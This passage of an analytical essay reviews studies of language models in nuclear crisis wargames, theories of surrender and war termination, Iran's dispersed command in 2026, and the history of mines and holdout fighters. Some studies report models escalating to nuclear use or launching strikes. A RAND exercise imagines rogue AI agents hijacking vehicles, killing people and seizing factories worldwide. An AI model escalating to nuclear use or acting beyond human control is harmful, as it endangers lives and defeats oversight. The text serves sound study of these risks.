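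The prompts also discouraged backing down. In the alliance scenario, backing down would cause allies to defect. A declining power that gave way would face challenges around the world, and a player that hesitated in the first-strike scenario faced annihilation. None of the seven scenarios described anything a leader might gain from compromise. Giving in meant losing territory without becoming safer, so a sensible person might also have refused.

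The rules don't fully explain why the models avoided concessions. A symbolic gesture of restraint, scored at −5, would have widened the gap in the example by only 5 points, yet no model tried one in about 650 moves. The models also didn't simply maximise territory. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, one side slowly lost ground for 40 turns and neither went beyond nuclear signalling. Payne had no human players to compare with, so it is unclear whether people would have conceded more often.

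Other simulations have ended differently. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that decisive victories were rare in its model runs and that stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining were the most common outcomes. Under Payne's rules, a stalemate at the time limit would still have produced a winner.

The prompts may also explain some of the personalities Payne finds in the models. He labels Gemini "The Madman", partly because it described its unpredictability as a tool. But the briefing for one of the two leaders already described him as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. Payne replies that models given the same briefing behaved very differently. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show where Gemini's language came from.

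### Goals or training?

Dustin League and William Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, expected their own AI players to escalate and were surprised when they did not. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe three versions of a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue:

1. The players set their own aims. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.
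2. Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
3. Red also received an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The game then turned nuclear.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models. They ran each version of their game only a few times and say so few runs cannot settle the cause. Their players also wrote moves in their own words, while Payne's chose from a menu, so either the goals or the way players chose moves could explain why their results differ from his. But the only change they mention between their second and third versions is Red's objective, so that is the most likely explanation for the nuclear use there.

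In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest that models may fail to back down because of the texts they are trained on, an explanation they call plausible but uncertain. The classic works on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's and Kahn's, analyse threats and resolve, and far fewer authors have explained how to end a limited nuclear war or tolerate a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, to make their threats credible. Officials voice their doubts in private, so those doubts rarely appear in training texts.

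They wrongly credit Payne with the idea that training on human feedback makes models eager to escalate, when he argues that it held GPT-5.2 back. Training texts alone can't explain why GPT-5.2 was so cautious in one set of scenarios and so aggressive in another. But both explanations could be partly right. A model may have learned many arguments for escalation from its training texts and may use them mainly when the prompt gives it something it must win.

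Panda and Reddie also think it a category error to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames exist to study human judgement. That is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what a president would do. The objection matters less for studying how machines respond to threats, which requires evidence about machines.

League and Dawson propose an experiment to tell the explanations apart. Researchers would keep one model and one scenario fixed, then vary whether players choose their own goals and whether they pick moves from a menu. That makes four versions, which they estimate would need a few hundred runs in total. If nuclear use rose whenever the game assigned a goal, with or without a menu, the goal would be the likely cause. If nuclear use was common in all four versions, the model or the scenario would be the more likely cause.

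The answer matters because analysts have begun to use models as stand-in opponents. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates one in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. If a game's rules made such an opponent refuse every compromise, officers playing against it might wrongly conclude that a real government would refuse too. Finding that models escalate because of the goals they are given would be only partly reassuring, because a government that consulted one in a real crisis would probably give it goals too.

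### Newer models and other prompts

Later experiments support the view that small changes in a prompt can matter a great deal. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to make the last move in a ten-round contest. The model advised Alpha, which had nuclear weapons, against Beta, which had none. A launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win and did not mention civilians or morality.

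Launching always wins this game, so the variation in launch rates is more informative than the high rates themselves. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when Alpha could win no other way, but never when Alpha was level or ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs even when Alpha was certain to win without launching, but in none of the Japanese runs. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all the analysis in English, Sonnet's launch rate rose to 93%. When the instruction asked for analysis in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

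Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked models single questions instead of running a contest, and found far less nuclear use. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, and the options were no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, though nuclear threats made up between 8% and 22%. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation 58% of the time. Unlike in Payne's games, no opponent could exploit that restraint. The options also included no concessions, so the experiment does not test whether models back down.

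GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its behaviour varied widely:

| Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Crisis game without a deadline | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 1 of 6 games |
| Crisis game with a deadline | Reached that level in all 8 games |
| Last move against an opponent that cannot retaliate, in English | Launched in all 90 runs |
| Single question with five options | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

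The rows count different things, so the rates are not directly comparable. But anyone who saw only one row would badly misjudge the model's behavior in at least one of the others. The model launched most readily when it had a last chance to win, which fits League and Dawson's suspicion about goals.

Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government trying to deter an opponent that relied on such a model could therefore test its own copy and still not know what advice the opponent would receive.

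### How do people compare?

People also escalate over the course of a crisis. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave people and models the same geopolitical scenarios, and both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The people's choices fell in the middle of the range. In economic decisions, the people and two of the models preferred to coordinate with partners, while Claude, Mistral and Qwen leaned towards sanctions and supply-chain interference.

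*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland and compares its models' actions with how governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. However, models may have learned that history from their training texts, which would make the comparison less informative. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier.

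A fairer test of whether models can back down would give people and models the same crisis with a real way out. In Payne's game, a side that falls five points behind is totally defeated. A revised version could let a side three points behind accept a ceasefire, which would end the game at once and let that side keep what it still held. If the models accepted about as often as people did, Payne's rules would be the best explanation for the lack of concessions. If the models kept fighting where people accepted the ceasefire, the cause would more likely be the models themselves.

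## Who can surrender, and can they make their forces stop?

Payne's simulation had no rule for accepting a ceasefire. Real governments can accept one, but the killing stops only if their forces obey. An enemy deciding whether to make peace has to judge how likely those forces are to obey.

### What a beaten side still has to sell

In *Strategic surrender*, Kecskemeti (1958) applied his idea of surrender as a bargain to four cases from the Second World War. Amrine (1958), reviewing the book under the same title for an American air force magazine, thought Kecskemeti had shown that all four losers still had something to bargain with.

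| Surrender | What the loser could still offer | What it gained | Did its forces stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, June 1940 | A fleet and colonies that Germany could not easily seize | A government of its own and an unoccupied zone | Mostly |
| Italy, September 1943 | A fleet and an army that the Allies hoped to use against Germany | Recognition as a "cobelligerent" | Most of the fleet sailed to the Allies, but the army fell apart |
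| Germany, May 1945 | An early end to the fighting in the west | Time for 2.5 to 3 million soldiers and civilians to escape the Soviet advance | Yes, within days |
| Japan, August 1945 | An order that could disarm millions of troops, many of them overseas | The emperor kept his throne | Almost all, after the emperor's order |

The Allies let Emperor Hirohito stay partly because they expected Japanese troops to obey him. Italy's government, by contrast, could not deliver the army the Allies had bargained for. Its leaders fled Rome as German troops moved in, leaving the army without clear orders, and the Germans disarmed hundreds of thousands of Italian soldiers.

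Surrender usually requires more than holding fire. Vagts (1959) quotes a definition in which control of the loser's remaining forces passes to the winner. The winner can collect the loser's tanks, but to take control of an underwater drone on patrol, the winner would need the drone's location, its codes and a way to reach it.

According to an account published by IRSEM, a French military research institute, Kecskemeti criticised the Allied demand for unconditional surrender, which Roosevelt and Churchill had adopted in January 1943 to placate Stalin. He warned that if the winner refuses to deal with the enemy's leaders and waits for their government to collapse, nobody may be left with the authority to surrender. He also thought a better policy could have ended the war with Japan much earlier, though Amrine felt Kecskemeti played down the effect of the atomic bombs.

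### Governments that cannot agree to stop

Kecskemeti's bargain is simplest if one person can decide for the losing side. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, stressed in *Every War Must End* (1971) that governments at war are usually divided. Officials who want peace risk being accused of treason. Leaders who started the war may expect to lose their jobs or their lives if they are defeated, so they can benefit from fighting on even when it harms the country. Tuck, who writes on war termination, gives the example of Germany, which by mid-1944 could no longer win but fought until May 1945.

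On 9 August 1945, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war, the six men who directed Japan's war effort split three to three over whether to demand any surrender terms beyond preserving the emperor's position, and Hirohito had to decide.

With autonomous weapons, it would matter which faction held the stop codes. If a foreign minister signed a ceasefire while an admiral who opposed it controlled the drones, the enemy would have an agreement with someone who could not stop them.

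### A promise the winner cannot trust

The economists Baliga and Sjostrom point out that a disputed territory is not enough to explain a war, because the two sides could have settled and avoided destroying things they could have divided between them. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave several reasons why they might fight anyway. One is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to fighting, but at least one would later have reason to break it. A government that expects to be much stronger in five years can promise not to exploit its strength, but its neighbour has little reason to believe the promise.

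Fearon's problem concerns what a government will want to do later. A leader who cannot halt his weapons may sincerely want to keep his promise, but the winner still has the same reason to keep attacking. The usual remedies also work less well. A third country could threaten to punish the leader for breaking a ceasefire, but the threat would not enable him to recall his drones.

Suppose the winner expects to lose another 2,000 people if it fights to the end. If it stops and the enemy's weapons stop too, it loses nobody. If it stops and they keep attacking, it loses 8,000, because it has given up the chance to destroy them. Let *f* be the chance that the halt fails. Stopping is better only if

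*f* × 8,000 < 2,000,

so *f* must be below 25%. A leader with a 30% chance of failing to reach his weapons can't meet that condition, even if the winner trusts him completely. But he could still improve his offer by revealing where the weapons are. If that cut the winner's losses after a failed halt from 8,000 to 5,000, stopping would cost it 1,500 on average, and it should accept.

A winner that keeps attacking may destroy the transmitters the loser needs to send a stop order. A successful halt would then be even less likely, which would seem to confirm the winner's doubts.

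### Killing the people who could surrender

Attacking an enemy's leaders can end a war quickly if its forces depend on their orders. If the leaders have pre-delegated authority, the attack may instead remove the people who could call those forces off. The attacker therefore needs to know how the enemy organises its command, which most governments hide.

| Force | What it may do after its leaders die | Who could stop it |
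|---|---|---|
| Units that wait for central orders | Hold fire or fight without coordination | A successor, or the units themselves |
| Units with pre-delegated orders | Keep fighting | A successor who can reach them, or the units themselves |
| Autonomous weapons already released | Keep attacking until they run out of power or weapons | Someone with the codes and a working link |

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that a government hoping to end a nuclear war before both sides are destroyed needs an enemy command that can still negotiate and control its forces. He also wanted to spare enemy cities at first, so that the enemy government would still have something to lose.

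In 1980 President Carter signed a directive that put more emphasis on attacking Soviet leaders and command posts. But American war plans reportedly also included options to spare the leadership in Moscow, so that somebody could negotiate. The political scientist Stephen Cimbala examined the conflict between these two aims in his work on ending nuclear wars.

Other analysts doubted that either government could keep control for long. Desmond Ball argued in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981) that command systems would probably break down after a few dozen nuclear explosions. Blair judged in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that the American command network was far more vulnerable than the weapons it directed. Paul Bracken described in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) how attacks on command centres could leave isolated groups of forces still able to fight. A president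 who agreed to stop might then be unable to tell every surviving unit.

A later formal model by the finance scholar Ramos-Mercado includes this danger. In the model, combatants can negotiate only until one side wins decisively or communication breaks down, which can still happen during a pause in fighting.

Planning for surrender was politically awkward. In 1958 a newspaper reported that researchers working for the Pentagon were studying when the United States should give up. President Eisenhower was furious, and Congress banned spending on such studies. The newspaper had mistaken Kecskemeti's book, which did not discuss an American surrender, for such a study.

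### Britain's letters of last resort

The British prime minister writes the letters of last resort by hand soon after taking office, one for each of the four nuclear missile submarines. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened. The prime minister's options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. Before opening the letter, the commander is supposed to look for signs that the British state still exists. By some accounts, one of these signs is that BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

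The letters are much less suited to ending a war. If surviving officials reached a ceasefire three days after the attack, they would have to contact the submarine before it fired, and its commander might suspect a trick. The enemy could not bargain with the prime minister who wrote the letter, and it would not know what the letter ordered.

The commander could still wait, listen to foreign broadcasts and decide that firing would serve no purpose. An autonomous submarine with the same instructions might detect the loss of contact more reliably, but it could respond to a later ceasefire only if its programmers had anticipated one.

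### Iran's units in 2026

War tested Iran's use of pre-delegation in 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel began air strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The next day, drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman and injured a foreign worker, The Jerusalem Post reported, although Oman had been mediating between Iran and the United States. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that the attack "was not our choice". Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes him as saying that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance.

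On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to Iran's neighbours and said that Iranian forces should stop attacking them unless those countries attacked first. *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iranian missiles and drones were flying towards Gulf states as he spoke. Pezeshkian sat on a three-man council that had taken over from Khamenei. *Iran sends conflicting signals on war* (Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy, 2026) reports that another member, Gholam Hossein Mohseni-Ejei, wrote that intense attacks would continue.

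It is hard to tell how much control Iran had lost. The air strikes may have cut the units off from their leaders. The units may also have heard Pezeshkian and ignored him, since the Revolutionary Guard, which controls the ballistic missiles, had answered only to Khamenei. Or the leadership may have wanted the units' attacks and disowned them to calm the Gulf governments. Pezeshkian said forces "left without commanders" had acted on their own authority, but The New Arab's *Iran's Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* reports that he later recast his apology as concern for people distressed by the conflict.

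*Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles*, from the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy institute, points out that Iran attacked four Gulf states within hours, which suggests a plan. This is a good argument against the idea that leaderless units improvised the attacks, but it doesn't contradict Araghchi, because units following advance instructions would also be carrying out a plan.

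The April ceasefire offers better evidence on whether Iran's forces could stop. Iran said that word would take time to reach its units, according to The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire*. *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (2026), from the pro-Israel policy institute JINSA, counted 155 missiles and drones that Iran fired at Israel and Gulf states on 8 April after the ceasefire took effect, and 14 drones that it fired at Bahrain and Kuwait the next day. Israel also struck Iran after the ceasefire began, so some of the Iranian fire could have been retaliation.

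Washington chose to give the ceasefire time to take effect. Fox News quotes Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, as saying that ceasefires sometimes take time to hold and that Iran should get "the carrier pigeon" to its troops in remote places. He treated the late attacks as a communications problem, so they did not end the ceasefire. Iran did not bombard Israel again until 7 June, according to Associated Press (2026). Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that Iran's central military headquarters announced a halt the next day but threatened to resume if Israel's campaign in Lebanon continued.

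The April evidence suggests that Iran's dispersed command delayed the end of its attacks but didn't make stopping impossible. Human crews launched the missiles and drones, and a crew that hears about a ceasefire can stop launching. If the attacks had come from weapons that were already released and had no radios, Washington would have had to wait for each one to stop on its own, however quickly Iran told its forces about the ceasefire.

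Earlier strikes on commanders had helped to produce this arrangement. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) argues that Israel's attacks in June 2025 exposed the weakness of Iran's central command, so Iran put an older plan for dispersed command into effect in the next war. A government that attacks leaders once may therefore face forces that are harder to recall when it tries again. In a post reproduced by To Vima, Araghchi claimed that decentralised defence let Iran "decide when—and how—war will end". It probably did help Iran to refuse to stop, but it also slowed the ceasefire order once Iran's leaders wanted one.

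Iran's government also remained divided over terms. In August the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, assessed that opponents of concessions still guided negotiations, while Pezeshkian and Araghchi had less influence. Iklé described this difficulty, and better communications would not solve it.

### Would machines obey a surrender more readily?

Machines would not resist a surrender order out of pride, concern for their careers or fear of a treason trial, as people might. On the night before Hirohito's surrender broadcast, army officers occupied the palace grounds in Tokyo and searched for the recording to keep it from being aired. If Iran's units in April had been machines with working radios and valid codes, a single message might have stopped them in minutes.

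However, software can verify an order's code but not whether the sender has the right to surrender. If Mohseni-Ejei had held the codes in March, Iran's machines would have kept attacking, whatever Pezeshkian said. An enemy that stole the codes could also order a surrender nobody had agreed to.

Soldiers sometimes stop fighting without being ordered to. In March 2026 the Israeli military said that some Iranian missile crews had refused to go to launch sites because they feared air strikes, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). Israel had an interest in saying so, but there are many similar cases in history. Lehmann and Zhukov's (2017) study of mass surrender mentions eight Confederate generals and 7,700 troops who surrendered near the end of the American Civil War. They argue that a government struggles to deter an attack or make an opponent stop fighting when its own troops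 will not fight. Mass surrender can therefore push a stubborn government towards peace, but machines would keep fighting and so remove that pressure.

Let *r* be the chance that a stop order reaches a force. Suppose machines stop if and only if the order arrives, while people stop 90% of the time when it arrives and 30% of the time when it doesn't. People then stop with probability 0.9*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*), so machines are more likely to stop only if *r* is above 75%. When *r* is 90%, machines stop 90% of the time and people 84%. When *r* is 50%, machines stop 50% of the time and people 60%.

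These numbers are invented, but they illustrate when each side of the argument is likely to be right. Machines should make surrender easier for a government that is intact, united and in contact with them. Killing leaders and jamming radios both lower *r*, so the advantage disappears in the wars where surrender would be hardest to arrange even without machines.

### An attacker with nobody in charge

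A stop order requires someone with the right to send it. RAND used its "Robot Insurgency" exercise to explore what officials might do if nobody had that right. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. In total, 50 participants, about a third of them current or former US officials, played senior members of the National Security Council.

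In the first half, a cyberattack took over vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world, seizing factories among other things. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate.

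The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. Mobilising against China would have ruled out the cooperation they needed if a rogue AI was responsible, so a wrong guess could have been very damaging.

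Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, they had no government to threaten and nobody to offer terms to. They wanted a psychological analysis of the AI and a way to communicate with it. They also looked for ways to attack it, from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. Many doubted that the United States could respond effectively, and some wanted physical shutdown switches built into machines.

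The scenario gave the AI no known motive and kept it silent, so the exercise cannot show whether a real system would bargain. An AI with its own aims might have something to lose, and so a reason to accept terms. But if thousands of copies were acting separately, an agreement with one might not bind the rest. The players would then face the same problem as a winner negotiating with a government that had lost control of its army.

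Deterrence was still useful in the exercise because other governments could understand a threat. The players asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States dealt with the attack. They also wanted a back channel to the Chinese government, set up before any such crisis, so the two governments could coordinate against the AI.

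## What has happened when fighters and weapons outlasted the war?

RAND's players had to imagine an attacker that nobody could call off, but in real wars some forces have also kept killing after their governments wanted them to stop. A stop order ends an attack only if somebody sends it and the force receives it, believes it and is able to obey. Mines usually cannot receive such an order, and most of the people who fought on after 1945 either never heard it or thought it was a trick.

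### The U-boats that missed the recall

On 4 May 1945 Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had succeeded Hitler four days earlier, ordered German submarines to stop fighting. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Last Battle of the Atlantic* describes the order as a gesture of good faith during his negotiations with the British. The British official history, quoted in Hoheisel-Huxmann (2000), counts 45 submarines in the Atlantic at the time. Many did not receive the order, and some that did ignored it.

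At 5.40 p.m. on 5 May, more than nine hours after the order took effect, U-853 torpedoed the American coal ship *Black Point* off Rhode Island and killed 12 men. American ships hunted the submarine through the night and destroyed it, killing everyone aboard. The next morning a destroyer escort sank U-881, also with no survivors, as it manoeuvred to attack an aircraft carrier. The Naval History and Heritage Command thinks probably neither submarine had received the order. Submerged submarines could receive radio signals only near the surface, if at all.

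On 7 May U-2336 sank two freighters in the Firth of Forth, killing nine people. Its captain reportedly said that he had not heard the recall order, issued three days earlier. According to *Emil Klusmeier*, a short biography of the captain, he returned to Kiel and surrendered there a week later. That is consistent with his account, but a captain who had heard the order and wanted one last success might also have returned and surrendered.

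Repeating an order helps when recipients miss it by chance. Suppose Dönitz repeated a broadcast once a day, and each of the 45 boats had a 70% chance of hearing it each time. About 14 boats would miss the first broadcast, about four would still not have heard the order after the second, and about one after the third. Repetition doesn't help if a boat's radio is broken or a drone has no radio.

It also does little to overcome disbelief. U-234, a cargo submarine carrying uranium oxide to Japan, surfaced on 10 May and first learned of the surrender. Its captain suspected an Allied deception until he reached another German submarine captain, who confirmed the message. U-530 attacked convoys after the surrender announcement. Its captain feared what an Allied occupation would bring and took the boat to Argentina, arriving on 9 July.

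Human crews could at least stop an attack at the last moment. According to the British history, U-2511 came too close to miss, made a dummy attack and went deep. Its captain said he had already received the recall. A crew that wanted to surrender also needed a way to show it, so on 8 May a British admiral ordered the 49 boats at sea to surface and fly a black flag.

### Japan's distant armies

Japan had millions of troops overseas in August 1945, from Manchuria to New Guinea. American officials had foreseen that getting them all to surrender would be difficult. Draft surrender terms in the Office of the Historian's *SWNCC 21 Series* required Tokyo to order all its forces, "wherever situated", to stop fighting.

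Emperor Hirohito's broadcast at noon on 15 August was addressed to the public. *Hirohito Decides Fate of His Nation* notes that he never mentioned surrender or defeat, and that his courtly language and the poor sound left some listeners unsure whether he was urging them to resist an invasion. That afternoon Vice Admiral Matome Ugaki led 11 aircraft on a last suicide mission. He understood the broadcast, but he wrote in his diary that he had not received an official ceasefire order. Tokyo did not issue one to all its forces until the next day.

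The Japanese government then told General Douglas MacArthur, the Allied commander, that it expected the order to take 48 hours in Japan itself, six days in China, Manchuria and Korea, eight on the island of Bougainville, and 12 in New Guinea and the Philippines. It could not say whether front-line troops in New Guinea and the Philippines would hear of the order even then.

Some commanders knew of the surrender and objected. General Yasuji Okamura had about a million soldiers in China who did not consider themselves beaten, and he protested to Tokyo against surrendering them. Hirohito sent three princes of the imperial family to China, Manchuria and South-East Asia, one to each, to deliver his decision in person, and the main commands obeyed. An officer could dismiss a radio message as a forgery or the work of traitors around the throne, but it would have been much harder to say that to the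 emperor's relative.

The Allies added to the delay. According to a British despatch in The Gazette, MacArthur insisted that nobody carry out the surrender terms until Japan had formally signed them, which it did on 2 September. Some Allied officers flew into Japanese-held territory anyway to reach prisoners of war. Tokyo objected in a radio message of 20 August that they had come without notice and before the two sides had arranged the ceasefire. J.S.M. Washington (1945), the British military mission there, passed the message on. A garrison still waiting for its orders might well have shot at the officers.

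### Onoda's leaflets

The Japanese army sent Second Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to Lubang, a small island in the Philippines, on 26 December 1944 with orders to carry out sabotage. After the war ended, he and three companions hid in the jungle and kept fighting. *Hiroo Onoda* (2014) draws on his memoir, which explains how they convinced themselves that every attempt to bring them out was an enemy ploy. They examined leaflets announcing the surrender and decided that the Americans had forged them. One companion gave himself up in 1950, and the other two died in clashes with soldiers or police. By most counts the group killed about 30 islanders.

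Search parties later dropped messages from Onoda's family by air, according to The World War II Multimedia Database's *Hiroo Onoda Surrenders to Filipino Authorities*. In February 1974 a young traveller, Norio Suzuki, camped on the island and met him. Onoda still would not stop fighting without an order from his superior. Japan found his former commander, Yoshimi Taniguchi, who flew to Lubang in March and read Onoda the order. *March 12, 1974* gives that date for Onoda's return to Japan.

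Onoda's suspicion was less foolish than it looks, because an enemy at war also drops false leaflets. Suppose he thought there was a 1% chance that the war was over, and a 50% chance of seeing such leaflets if it was not. Finding one would raise his estimate only to about 2%. But if he thought there was a 0.1% chance that the enemy could get his real commander to deliver a false order, Taniguchi's arrival would raise his estimate from 1% to about 91%.

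A code agreed in 1944 might have convinced Onoda to surrender in 1945, provided that somebody in the defeated army had kept it. Instead, his surrender depended on an order from Taniguchi, who could easily have died before 1974. A weapon that accepts only one code has the same weakness. If the losing side burns its papers or its officers die, the code may be lost, and nobody can reason with the weapon as a traveller did with Onoda.

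### The rules of 1907

Long before this, diplomats had dealt with weapons that could not receive orders. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 left mines loose in busy waters. Their extensive use created pressure for international rules, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907* (1907). *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, covers mines that explode when a ship touches them.

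Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. Unanchored mines must become harmless within an hour after "the person who laid them ceases to control them". Governments must also do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless after a limited time. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit".

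The convention requires each government to do its utmost to remove its own mines after the war. If it anchored some off the enemy's coast, it must tell the enemy where they are, and the enemy then clears its own waters. This duty suits anchored mines because a chart of the minefield is still useful years later. A chart would not help with drifting mines, the closest thing in the convention to a mobile weapon without a controller, and these must become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them.

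The convention has large gaps. It binds governments only if every country in the war has joined, and *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study from the US Naval War College, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. A government without suitable mines had only to promise to convert its stock as soon as possible. The convention also doesn't cover modern influence mines, which explode without contact. The study nonetheless concludes that the convention has shaped customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally.

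Clearing mines took years even when the side that laid them wanted them gone. Australia began sweeping the waters around its coast and New Guinea in December 1945 and finished in August 1948, after clearing 1,816 mines. In September 1947 one of its ships, HMAS *Warrnambool*, hit a mine and sank, and four sailors died.

### Haiphong, 1972–73

When the United States mined Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, it planned for the mines' later clearance. Most of the country's imported war material and all its fuel came through the port. On 8 May 1972, nine aircraft from the carrier *Coral Sea* dropped 36 mines in the approaches, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam*. Navy Times' *Inside America's daring plan to mine Haiphong harbor* (2020) describes a sailor who worked about 44 hours straight to assemble the mines and enter their settings.

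Timers kept the mines inert for about three days. President Nixon announced the mining on television and told foreign ships they had three daylight periods to leave. The threat thus came with a believable assurance that a captain who sailed in time would be safe. A few ships left, but another 27, from the Soviet bloc and China, stayed in port for the rest of the year rather than risk the channel. By most accounts, other timers made the mines destroy themselves or go dead after a set number of months, so American aircraft had to return and lay more.

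According to the Navy's history, the mines and the bombing together eventually led Hanoi to negotiate an end to the war. Their effects are hard to separate because the United States was bombing the roads and railways from China at the same time.

In a protocol to the Paris agreement, signed on 27 January 1973, the United States promised to neutralise its mines in North Vietnam's coastal and inland waters. The 1907 rules would have required it only to disclose where the mines were and left North Vietnam to clear them. The operation, called End Sweep, began on 6 February. Helicopters towed sleds through the Haiphong channel to set off any live mines, and American instructors taught 50 North Vietnamese sailors to sweep mines. According to an American message from March, since released by the CIA, extra helicopters allowed the Navy to clear three ports at once.

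The helicopters set off very few mines, by most accounts only one, on 9 March. Most of the others had probably already expired. Much of End Sweep therefore went into proving that the water was safe. The U.S. Navy pumped polyurethane foam into an old landing ship until it was almost unsinkable, and in early April a volunteer crew took it through the channel eight times.

On 17 April Washington stopped sweeping mines. The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Breaks Pact, Halts Mine-Sweep, Recalls Delegate* reported that American officials accused North Vietnam of failing to keep all parts of the settlement and recalled their delegate to talks on economic aid. The Office of the Historian's *Attempting To Implement the Accords, February 1973–December 1973* records that Washington's complaints included the lack of a ceasefire in Laos and Cambodia and the North Vietnamese troops still in both countries. Henry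 Kissinger and Le Duc Tho, who had negotiated the agreement, met again in May. Sweeping resumed on 18 June and ended a month later.

Every mine in this case worked as its designers intended. The Americans, who had laid the mines, could clear them but chose to wait. Their leverage came more from doubt about whether the mines were still live than from the explosives, which had mostly gone dead. A ship's owner could not tell an expired mine from a live one, and the Americans did not tell Hanoi that the ports were free of American mines until after sweeping resumed. The gain was modest. Hanoi returned to talks that Washington had proposed in April, but the war went on, and North Vietnam took Saigon two years later.

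### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Mines also complicated the pause in the Iran war. American officials told Axios that Iran had laid dozens of mines in the Strait of Hormuz during the fighting and that an American naval drone had found more than 100 objects that might be mines. *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) reports that Iran claimed only it knew where the mines were, which supports the view that it laid some.

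Mines remained in the Strait of Hormuz after the ceasefire of early April. Later that month, The Irish Times' *How to demine the Strait of Hormuz?* (2026) predicted that clearing them would take weeks, even with European help. The work took about four and a half months. Navy SEALs worked in secret for about four of those months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy SEALs carried out covert four-month mine-clearing mission in Hormuz*. On 28 August American commanders declared the transit routes free of mines. Three days earlier, President Trump had made the broader claim that all international waters in the strait were clear.

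In a memorandum signed in mid-June, Iran promised to clear the mines. The American officials said it did not. The Siasat Daily's *Trump says mines cleared from Strait of Hormuz, warns Iran* dates the collapse of the peace talks that followed to early July, but there is no good evidence that the mines caused it. The mines did not end the April ceasefire either. They did give Iran something to bargain with after the shooting stopped, especially while nobody else had a map of the minefield, because such a map could have saved the sweepers months of searching.

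It is uncertain how much shipping the mines themselves kept away. Oil flows through the strait fell from more than 20 million barrels a day before the war to about 5 million on 24 August. But a British maritime agency classified 47 of the war's 68 shipping incidents as attacks, so captains had reasons besides mines to stay out. More than 500 ships also passed through a southern channel in one 30-day period.

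Trump warned that American forces would destroy any boat caught laying new mines, but Iran may be able to lay them without boats. *US cleared Hormuz mines* (Stephen N R, 2026) describes Iranian mines that rockets can carry into lanes the Americans have already swept.

### Landmines after the peace

On land, the number of victims can rise after a war ends because people return home to mined areas. The *Landmine Monitor 2026*, an annual count by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020 according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The Russian outlet The Insider reports that 1,955 were killed, 4,930 were injured and the fate of 44 is unknown. Civilians made up 84% of the casualties, and half of the civilian victims of known age were children, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian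 mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026).

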